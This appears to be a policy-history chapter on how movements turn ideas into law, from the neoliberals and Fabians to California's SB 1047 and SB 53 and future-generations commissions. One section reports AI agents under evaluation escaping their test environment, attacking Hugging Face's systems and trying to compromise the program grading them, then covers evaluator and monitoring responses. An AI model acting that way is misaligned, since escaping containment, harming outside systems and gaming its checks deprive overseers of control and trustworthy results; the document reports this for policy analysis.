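The free-market movement is the best-known example of keeping proposals ready. In August 1938, 26 scholars and writers met in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. The Depression had discredited free markets, and the group wanted an alternative to both socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire. One of them, Alexander Rüstow, coined the name neoliberalism for this alternative. The war soon interrupted their work.

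In 1947 Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist at the London School of Economics, invited 36 scholars to a meeting at Mont Pelerin in Switzerland. They founded a society where sympathetic academics could argue with each other, and it avoided publicity and propaganda.

Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read the Reader's Digest edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's 1944 attack on central planning, and asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. According to Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*, Hayek advised against it. Politicians follow opinions that teachers, journalists and other writers have already spread, Hayek said, so Fisher should reach those people first.

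Fisher made his money in factory-farmed chickens and founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955. Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon ran it for the next three decades, publishing short papers in which academics applied market ideas to particular questions. One of the first, by the economist Basil Yamey in 1960, attacked the practice of letting manufacturers fix shop prices. A Conservative government largely banned the practice in 1964. But Harris later remembered the institute's early supporters as a "scorned, dismissed, heretical minority", and its broader programme made little progress for years.

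The Volker Fund, which drew on a Kansas City furnishings fortune, was the movement's main early patron in America. It paid for Americans to attend the 1947 meeting, and it paid Hayek's salary when he moved to the University of Chicago in 1950. Hayek had already arranged for the fund to support Aaron Director there. Director became one of the founders of law and economics.

The movement's opportunity came in the 1970s. Most economists had agreed with John Maynard Keynes that governments should play a large part in managing the economy, and many thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. In 1967 the Chicago economist Milton Friedman predicted that this would stop working once people came to expect the inflation. During the next decade inflation and unemployment rose together, a combination known as stagflation, and British inflation passed 24 per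 cent in 1975. Friedman and his allies had an explanation and a set of policies, including control of the money supply, deregulation and the sale of state industries. Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979, and Ronald Reagan, who was elected American president in 1980, both took advice from economists in the movement.

In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until events made politicians want them.

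### Luck, business money and exaggerated influence

Much of this history comes from the movement. Vaughan warns that successful movements rewrite their past, and repeats an admirer's claim that the Soviet Union would not have collapsed without Fisher and his institute. Muehlhauser consulted histories by both supporters and critics for his Open Philanthropy case studies. He found the usual story roughly accurate but thought it understated the role of luck and, above all, of big business.

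The movement did not cause the oil shocks that worsened inflation or control when elections were held. James Callaghan, the Labour prime minister, decided against calling an election in the autumn of 1978, when he might have won, and a winter of strikes then helped Thatcher beat him.

Policy had also begun to change under the movement's opponents. In 1976 Callaghan told his party that Britain could no longer spend its way out of a recession. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, deregulated the airlines and in 1979 appointed Paul Volcker to run the Federal Reserve. Volcker restricted the money supply to bring down inflation. A supporter might take this as proof that the ideas had spread beyond one party, but it is equally possible that any government facing such inflation would have acted similarly.

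Critics also think the victory of free-market ideas was less complete than people claim. Thatcher's government kept missing its money-supply targets and gave up the main one in the mid-1980s, and it left the National Health Service funded by taxes. The movement probably had more influence on choices that inflation did not force, such as selling the telephone company. Without the institute's papers, the government would still have had to fight inflation, but it might not have thought of privatising badly run state industries.

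The influence of business is harder to separate from the influence of the ideas. By 1987 the Institute of Economic Affairs had 250 major corporate supporters, and many companies stood to gain from lower taxes and lighter regulation.

### Ideas that cost rich interests money

Safety rules for AI would impose costs on some of the richest companies in the world, so the free-market movement is a poor guide to whether such rules can succeed. Baumgartner and colleagues offer some better evidence. On sixteen issues where business interests alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and the coalitions won seven. Business won nine of eleven other issues where it faced labour. The numbers are small, but they suggest that advocates can often win despite business opposition.

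One successful rule reduced the sulphur in petrol. Oil refiners opposed it, but car makers sided with environmentalists because a report had shown that it would cut harmful emissions much more than redesigning engines would. The Bush administration, which withdrew the mining rule, later extended this one to diesel. A measure that costs one industry money can succeed if it spares another industry a larger cost.

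A crisis can also overcome business opposition, though usually only on the issue that alarmed people. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his opponents had removed the most important provisions from his bill. Americans then learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in other countries, had nearly gone on sale in the United States. Within three months Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Kefauver had also wanted to lower prices by weakening drug patents, but the scandal did not revive that part of his plan.

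### The Hugging Face break-in as a policy window

AI policy had its own crisis in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on hacking problems when the agents escaped from their closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents also tried to compromise the program grading their work. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

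Some proposals were ready, and Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* how several appeared together in early June. President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government checks on the most capable models before release. Two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents many of the necessary pieces as already in place.

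Plans for slowing AI down were much less developed. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter does not mention the break-in. Its signatories feared that companies close to automating AI research would lose control of the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of progress, because those tools did not yet exist.

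A week later, the forecasting group AI Futures tried to supply one. Its recent international plan was detailed, but assumed that countries would cooperate before the United States regulated its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent most of a week devising domestic measures, which they presented in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They admitted that none was as well thought through as the international plan, and hoped that within a few months they would have something they could firmly support.

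#### Embedded evaluators

The proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies advanced fastest. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were the break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. The first step was to give evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second was coordination between companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI made the same commitment.

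Admitting evaluators was easier than the other steps because a company could do it without a new law or its competitors' agreement. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee provided a precedent. Amodei's second step, coordinated slowing, is legally risky because a court could treat competitors who agree to develop products more slowly as a cartel restricting output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks existing exemptions give only partial protection, so this step may need a new law.

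By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They could not access customer data or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators with more limited access, SecureBio and Accenture.

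These terms are better than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI first sought, which Reuters reported would have given the companies significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies still choose their evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but thought the companies had fallen short of it because real employee-like access would expose their trade secrets.

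#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company commits to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors review the results.

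The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Among the available proposals, the administration had taken up those that companies already accepted.

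At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the end of 2026 for the internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. The companies would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The table shows how the main proposals had fared by that point.

| Proposal | State before July 2026 | State in early December 2026 |
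|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports | METR staff work inside Anthropic; OpenAI has promised similar access |
| Audits and board oversight | Common practice in corporate finance | Six companies have agreed, with deadlines but no penalties |
| Federal law on advanced AI | A draft bill and OpenAI's plan | Congress has passed neither |
| American limits on the pace of AI | Little detailed work | Outlines only |
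| International limits on the pace of AI | A detailed plan from AI Futures | No agreement on pace; the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

#### Unfinished proposals and a new Congress

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, more than four months after the break-in, still offered only what Amodei called an "early outline" of a law. It proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader rules on the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks.

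Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would bind a company determined to evade it. He can't see how to write requirements for a risk report that would prevent such a company from making its report look reassuring. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. People who want change often disagree like this. On 22 of the 98 issues in the lobbying study, groups seeking different changes worked against each other, while the defenders of existing policy were nearly always united.

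Some critics object more to the source of the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company led the race and prepared to sell shares. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Neither objection shows that embedded evaluators are a bad idea, but companies can afford to keep staff working on policy all the time, so the most complete proposals may well be theirs when a crisis comes.

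The elections of November 2026 may have improved the prospects for AI safety rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats on at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He also reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The lobbying study estimated a 6 per cent chance of policy change within two years when the administration defends existing policy, which is a rough guide to the reformers' odds. Most of the issues in the study were far less prominent than AI, though Baumgartner and colleagues found that publicity had little effect on the odds.

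Wiblin suggests starting with measures that already have support in both parties, such as making companies protect their models from theft by foreign governments. Reformers could also attach provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Kingdon also counted regular budgets and renewals of expiring laws as policy windows. Unlike crises, these have dates that reformers can plan for.

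## Turning research into law and administration

**Policy translation** means turning an idea or research finding into a text, budget or procedure that officials can adopt. Even an official who accepts a finding can't act on it until someone has written down what to change, who will do it and what it will cost.

Advocates first find the person who has the power to make the change, often someone less prominent than a minister. A mayor can reword a tax reminder alone, but abolishing a local authority takes an act of Parliament. The advocate then drafts a text in the form this person uses, such as a clause for a legislator or a template for a tax office, and presents it as a way to achieve something the official already wants. Once the rule is adopted, the advocate checks whether anyone uses it. A British housing law of 1890 let rural authorities build cottages, but the power depended on the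 definition of a lodging house, and hardly anybody noticed it until the Fabian Society published a leaflet five years later.

### The Fabian Society and permeation

In 1887, three years after its founding, the society published a programme in which it demanded salaries for members of Parliament, taxes on rent and interest, free schooling, an eight-hour day and votes for all adults. Roughly 70 per cent of British adults could not vote at the time.

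The Fabians had too few members to win these things at elections, so they relied mostly on **permeation**, which meant advising people who already held power, whatever their party. Margaret Cole, a later Fabian who wrote a history of the society, compared it to honeycombing. Fabians tried to convert key people to socialism, or to one item of the programme, and then followed up to make sure that resolutions were carried out. These people did not have to join, and Cole thought it was often better if they didn't. She sometimes had the impression that the Fabians pictured a Britain in which every important person had an anonymous Fabian advising him, though they never came close to achieving that.

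The playwright Bernard Shaw claimed to have launched the Newcastle Programme, which the Liberal Party adopted in 1891, at a meeting of fewer than twenty people. By his account, he went to the Liberal association of South St Pancras, which had about ten members, and demanded a seat on its executive. He then brought the meeting a bundle of resolutions in Sidney Webb's handwriting. The Liberal candidate thought they looked complicated, so Shaw moved them himself, without reading most of them aloud, and the candidate seconded them. They passed unanimously, and that night a newspaper received a report of the admirable speech the candidate had supposedly made. Shaw may have exaggerated his role, since he enjoyed a good story and many other Liberals wanted the same reforms. The party took office in 1892 but carried out little of the programme, which disappointed the Fabians.

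Shaw and Webb disagreed about the purpose of permeation. Webb believed that nothing happened in England without the consent of a small practical class in London, "not 2000 in number", and that experts could win these people over by reasoning with them. He saw no need for a new party. Shaw thought workers and property owners had opposing interests, and he joined Liberal associations to draw their radical members out into a party of their own.

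For a short time in 1893 the two men wanted the same thing, and together they wrote an attack on the Liberal government that urged the trade unions to raise £30,000 and run fifty candidates. The unions did not provide the money. The attack offended friendly ministers, several Liberal Fabians resigned, and Beatrice Webb came to regard it as a mistake. Advisers need the goodwill of people in office, and the Fabians had lost much of it by promoting a party that did not yet exist.

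### The London School of Economics

Henry Hutchinson, a Derby solicitor who gave money to the Fabian Society, died in July 1894. His will left much of his estate to trustees, including Sidney Webb, for "the propaganda and other purposes" of the society and its socialism. The family's lawyer wrote to Webb on 2 August. By LSE's account, two days later Webb was discussing his plan to use the money for a school in London modelled on the École Libre des Sciences Politiques in Paris.

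LSE's *Our history* puts the bequest at £20,000, while Edward Pease, the society's secretary and one of the trustees, remembered it as less than £10,000. The larger figure is probably close to the value of the whole estate, and the smaller one is what was left after gifts to the family.

A school of economics was not obviously socialist propaganda, so the trustees asked a barrister, R. B. Haldane, whether they could spend the money on teaching economics and politics, according to Sue Donnelly, the LSE's archivist. He advised that they could, and that they need not consult the society. In February 1895 they set aside £500 to start the school as an experiment. Webb also chaired the London County Council's Technical Education Board, which granted another £500 in May. His post on the board helped the LSE about as much as the legacy did, because that grant was the school's largest source of income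 in its early years.

The trustees kept no special control over the school. Pease explained that they wanted the best teaching available and expected it to support their politics. If it did the opposite, they preferred to see their theories discredited. They also wanted officials to learn things the old universities did not teach, such as how New Zealand dealt with strikes and how cities ran their tramways. Clement Attlee, the prime minister whose government built the welfare state, had lectured at the LSE, and William Beveridge, who wrote the plan for the welfare state, directed the school from 1919 to 1937. But founders who leave an institution free to follow the evidence can't count on it to keep supporting their politics, and the LSE also employed Friedrich Hayek, whose admirers later tried to undo much of what Attlee had built.

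### The Education Act of 1902

The Fabians had their most detailed influence on a law under a Conservative government. Elected school boards ran some English schools. Churches ran others, which taught more than half the country's children and were short of money. Councils paid for technical education. A court ruling had restricted what the school boards could teach, so ministers had to act.

The Fabian Society's *The Education Muddle and the Way Out* (1901) complained that some places had two or three public authorities spending money on different schools while others had none. It proposed moving education to the councils and giving public money to the church schools. Webb wrote it, and two Fabians who sat on the London School Board opposed him. The members argued over drafts for more than a year. Civil servants were so keen to see the result that the society sent them proofs before publication.

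The Act of 1902 went further than the pamphlet. Webb had assumed that the school boards of the largest cities were too strong to remove, but Arthur Balfour, who steered the bill through the Commons, abolished them too. The society also asked for changes on eighteen points, and Pease recorded that nearly all became law. In 1903, the Commons accepted eleven of the society's thirteen amendments to a separate bill for London.

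Pease admitted he could not estimate how far the pamphlet had influenced the people who drafted the bill. Robert Morant, the official who did most to shape the bill, wanted the school boards gone for his own reasons. The amendments are better evidence of influence because they changed a text the government had already written, though some probably had other supporters.

### The failed campaign against the Poor Law

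Beatrice Webb had less success with the Poor Law, the system of poor relief that Parliament had made deliberately harsh in 1834. To get help, a man fit to work had to enter a workhouse, where conditions had to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. In 1905 the government appointed her to a royal commission on the Poor Law. The commission split, and in 1909 she and three colleagues signed a Minority Report, which proposed to abolish the Poor Law and divide its work among specialised services for health, education, pensions and employment.

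Beatrice Webb had a usable text, worked out in great administrative detail, and within a year it had sold 25,000 copies. But the commission's split made it easier for ministers to resist both reports. The Webbs started a national campaign of public meetings instead of lobbying ministers in private. Winston Churchill, then in the Cabinet, told Beatrice to leave the country alone and convert the Cabinet. She replied that she wanted to change how people thought about destitution, and that she doubted the Cabinet could be converted.

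David Lloyd George, the chancellor, was meanwhile preparing a scheme of health and unemployment insurance, which let the government act on poverty without rebuilding local administration. The Fabians opposed the insurance bill, but it became law in 1911. Pease, who had disagreed with them, wrote a few years later that anybody who proposed repealing it would be thought a lunatic. The Health Foundation notes that Poor Law institutions went on treating uninsured people.

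The Fabian Society's *From the Workhouse to Welfare* (2009), a collection of essays for the report's centenary, calls this perhaps the most important failure in the history of welfare. Parliament abolished the local boards that ran the workhouses in 1929 and the Poor Law itself in 1948. Beveridge, who had done research for the Webbs during the commission, wrote that his 1942 report stemmed from what "all of us had imbibed from the Webbs". Attlee had been a part-time organiser of the campaign. A society celebrating its own past is likely to stress such links, and two world wars and the unemployment between them also changed opinion a great deal. Still, the campaign achieved the purpose Beatrice Webb had described to Churchill, at least among the young people who worked on it.

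### Did the Fabians cause these reforms?

After 1910 the Fabians put more effort into the Labour Party. Sidney Webb drafted much of the constitution that Labour adopted in 1918, including Clause Four, which committed the party to common ownership of industry. In his introduction to the Fabian Society's essays, Sunder Katwala describes the clause as a moderates' charter, meant to offer British workers an alternative to the Bolshevik revolution.

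Effective altruists have noticed their resemblance to the Fabians, as in the forum post *The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement*. A later history of the society on the Effective Altruism Forum listed its demands of 1887 and noted how many had become law. One reader objected that this did not show that the Fabians had caused these changes. The reader added that having influential supporters did not prove much either, since many influential people had once backed PlayPumps, a charity whose roundabout-powered water pumps worked badly. Another reader thought many of the ideas were already circulating at the time.

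The author replied that the post was meant to draw lessons and that proving causation would take far more space, but also named three routes of influence that historians can trace: Labour's 1918 constitution, the Education Act and the LSE. These vary in strength. The LSE would almost certainly not have existed without the Fabians. Webb's authorship of the constitution is well documented, although Labour would have adopted some constitution without him. For the Education Act, the evidence is mainly the similarity between two texts.

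Early historians largely accepted the Fabians' account of themselves as the people who gave socialism a foothold in Britain. From the mid-twentieth century, Eric Hobsbawm and others dismissed them as marginal, because Labour had grown out of the trade unions and the Independent Labour Party, which many Fabians had neglected. On the evidence here, the Fabians influenced the form of reforms more than whether they happened.

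### Experiments on how officials use evidence

Historical cases can't separate the effect of advice from everything else going on at the time. Experiments can, at least for small decisions.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention about a cheap and effective policy, sending taxpayers reminder letters. Those who came took home a printed brief. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using reminders 15 to 24 months later by 33 per cent, according to Columbia Business School, or 10 percentage points, according to Hjort and colleagues. Together, these figures imply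 that the share rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent.

Lack of information was the obstacle here, since some mayors would have sent the letters earlier if they had known about the research. But this was a very favourable case. The letters cost little, bring in revenue and need nobody else's consent, none of which is true of a safety rule for a powerful industry.

The way evidence is presented also affects how officials respond to it. *All a-board* (2023) describes a randomised study of more than 2,000 education officials, who changed their views more when the evidence came with a clear account of how the research was done. They also preferred findings from places like their own. The Brazilian officials, on average, valued studies from rich and poor countries equally.

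In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their letters, emails and other messages, such as a clearer reminder to pay a bill. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases, and changes with strong results were not much more likely to be adopted than those with weak results. The best predictor was whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Cities kept about two-thirds of the changes to existing messages but only about 12 per cent of the new messages. An existing letter goes out every year with whatever wording is on file, while somebody has to remember and pay for a new one. The comparison between new and existing messages was not randomised, so other differences may explain part of the gap. If the lack of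 a routine is the bottleneck, a reformer does better to amend something the government already does, as the Fabians did with the education bills.

Max Crowley and colleagues tested a remedy for a third problem, that legislators and researchers seldom know each other. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to a programme that put them in touch over child and family policy or to a comparison group. Offices in the programme later rated research as more useful for understanding issues, and their members introduced about 23 per cent more bills that referred to research. Most bills in Congress never become law, so the study can't show whether any law improved.

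### California's two AI safety bills

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to turn years of argument about catastrophic AI risk into legal duties. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

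Wiener changed the bill repeatedly to meet objections. He dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for such changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did several Democratic members of Congress. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Californian legislators had not overridden a veto for more than forty years, so in practice Wiener had needed Newsom's agreement.

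Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm in sensitive settings. Supporters of the bill suspected that he was also protecting an industry important to the state's budget. He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it favoured outside evaluation and legal protection for whistleblowers. It did not endorse any particular bill.

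Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he expanded it to include much of what the report recommended. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above the same computing threshold, with yearly revenue over $500 million |
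| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

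The expert report made the second bill easy for Newsom to sign, because the bill's main ideas came from people he had chosen. Wiener gave up a lot in exchange. SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but sets no standard for how good those precautions must be, and it drops the outside audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030. But a company now breaks the law if it violates its own published framework. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents companies report, and the state's technology department must advise each year on whether the act's definitions are out of date.

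New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Officials in another state could adopt the Californian text with modest changes, much as Brazilian mayors could copy a reminder letter.

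A different Californian bill, SB 813, originally offered AI developers some protection from lawsuits in return for outside checks. The attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and the protection would apply if a certified model later caused harm. Opponents feared that companies would seek out a lenient certifier and escape liability. The bill did not pass in 2025.

The federal government could block all these state measures. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could pass a law that overrides them altogether.

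### Policy centres and fellowships

Few legislators employ anyone who could have drafted SB 53, and two kinds of organisation try to supply that expertise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its staff write short reports for officials, translate Chinese policy documents and brief congressional committees. Some then move into government. Saif Khan mapped the supply chain for advanced computer chips at CSET, and was working at the White House by October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His research was clearly relevant, but the government had started tightening such controls before CSET published it.

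The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also started with Open Philanthropy's support, pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. This goes further than Crowley's programme because the expert works in the office every day and can help draft bills. The host gets a skilled employee without paying a salary.

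Such arrangements have attracted suspicion, as permeation always does. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were advising Congress on AI rules and that their programme's main funder had close ties to leading AI companies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as biased algorithms. Some also thought that licences for powerful models, which several people in the funder's network favoured, would protect the largest companies from competition. Horizon replies that fellows work for their host offices and that it does not tell them what to recommend.

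Outside funders have paid for congressional fellows since at least the 1970s, when scientific societies began sending scientists to Capitol Hill. AI companies also employ far more lobbyists than Horizon has fellows. But a funder as dominant as Coefficient Giving is in AI safety can influence advice without giving instructions, by choosing which programmes exist and who gets into them. Congressional offices could reduce that influence by publishing who pays each fellow and by taking fellows from programmes with different backers.

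## Public bodies meant to outlast their founders

A later legislature could repeal California's SB 53, and a later governor could cut the budget of the office that reads the companies' incident reports. Opponents of a law keep lobbying after it passes, while many of its supporters move on. The public also loses interest, especially if the law works and the disaster it was meant to prevent never happens.

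### Why some reforms last

Some programmes gain defenders among the people they benefit, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. The American state pension, Social Security, dates from 1935, and its recipients became one of the best-organised groups in the country. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cuts.

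Feedback can also destroy a programme. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, public health insurance for old people, to cover catastrophic illness, and charged richer pensioners extra for it. Many of them already had similar cover, and they protested so fiercely that Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they passed. He argues that the lasting ones destroyed the existing network of agencies, committees and lobbies that had kept the old policy going. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it closed the board that had controlled fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, some old ones went bankrupt, and the survivors rebuilt their networks, so few people had a reason to bring the board back. The tax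 reform of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but the same congressional committees kept the power to grant new ones and used it over the years.

Patashnik's verdict on the 1990s reform of government purchasing was mixed. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports that career officials supported the changes and that new technology suppliers gained from them. The reform also abolished a forum where losing bidders had challenged technology contracts. But the old interest groups survived, and Congress made purchasing policy much as before.

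Airline deregulation is an awkward model for measures against long-term risk. The policy needed no staff or money once the Civil Aeronautics Board had closed, whereas a safety regulator needs both every year. Future generations also can't object to a proposal to close the regulator.

People alive today therefore need their own reasons to defend such a regulator. Some may benefit now, for example from a system for detecting engineered pandemics that also detects ordinary influenza. Others may have built careers on the work, or run firms that have already paid to comply and don't want to compete with firms that haven't. But a profession may protect its jobs after the danger has passed, and established firms may support a rule mainly because it keeps newcomers out.

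### Four bodies for future generations

Several countries have created public bodies to speak for future people. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to one of its committees. According to the World Future Council's *Knesset Paper* (2016), the commission covered areas including the environment, natural resources and science. It could initiate bills, demand information from government departments, and demand time to prepare an opinion on a bill. A well-timed delay can kill a bill, and NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an entry in a directory of sustainable development councils, cites the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto.

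The commission worked mostly on bills still in committee, which makes its effects hard to trace. The Knesset did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006. A researcher quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, a British charity, said this was because members disliked the cost and thought the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had gone beyond providing facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

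Hungary's ombudsman for future generations came out of a campaign that an environmental group had begun in 2000. Parliament created the post in 2007 and the following year elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, who had a staff of about 35. He could investigate complaints, demand documents, call on polluters to stop and ask for the suspension of official permits. His office helped opponents of a NATO radar station on a hill above the city of Pécs, which the courts eventually blocked. In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into one, and the representative of future generations became a deputy with a much smaller staff and little power to act alone. The post still has some influence. In 2018, after the deputy had argued against it, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people sink wells without a permit.

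Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 of the country's 200 members of parliament and a very small secretariat. It began as a temporary committee in 1993, during a severe recession, and became permanent in 2000. The government sends parliament a report on the long-term future once in each term, and the committee replies. It also studies new technologies, but it normally handles no bills and cannot delay any. Its main effect may be on its own members, who spend four years thinking about the long term and sometimes go on to govern. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it in the 2000s, later became prime minister, though nobody can say how much the experience changed the way he governed.

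The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires more than forty public bodies to pursue seven long-term goals. It also created a commissioner, with a budget of roughly £1.6 million a year and 20 to 30 staff. The commissioner can review how a public body makes decisions and recommend changes. The body must follow the recommendations or explain publicly why it won't, but the commissioner cannot block a decision or impose a fine.

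The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. Wales's first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost and said he gave more weight to environmental damage than the planning inspector had, so Howe can claim only part of the credit. The act has been weaker in court. When parents used it to challenge the closure of a school, a judge called its main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

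| Body | Strongest power | Size | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Commission for Future Generations | Could delay bills and initiate its own | Small office | Ended in 2006 after five years |
| Hungary, ombudsman | Could seek to halt harmful projects | About 35 staff | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Finland, Committee for the Future | Replies to a government report | 17 members, very small secretariat | Permanent since 2000 |
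| Wales, commissioner | Public bodies must answer recommendations | About £1.6 million a year | Still operating |

Of the four bodies, the two that could obstruct a government lost their powers, while the two that could only advise survived. This is probably partly because ministers feel a delay immediately, while voters hardly notice when the body that caused it disappears. But four cases is a very small sample, and Hungary's government reorganised all its ombudsmen at once, so Fülöp's office might have shrunk even if it had never obstructed the government.

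Central banks and constitutional courts obstruct governments far more than Shoham did, and most of them survive. When a government threatens its central bank, investors sell the country's bonds, which immediately raises the cost of borrowing. The Israeli commission had no comparable defenders. Wales was better prepared than Israel. In an essay for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, Peter Davies, who helped develop the Welsh post, traces it to a duty to promote sustainable development in the first Government of Wales Act. Welsh officials had therefore worked with a version of the idea for years before the National Assembly for Wales created a commissioner.

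### Proposals for longtermist institutional reform

Most of these bodies have focused on the environment and public services. John and MacAskill propose a broader set of changes to address the gaps in knowledge, motive and institutions that they blame for political short-sightedness.

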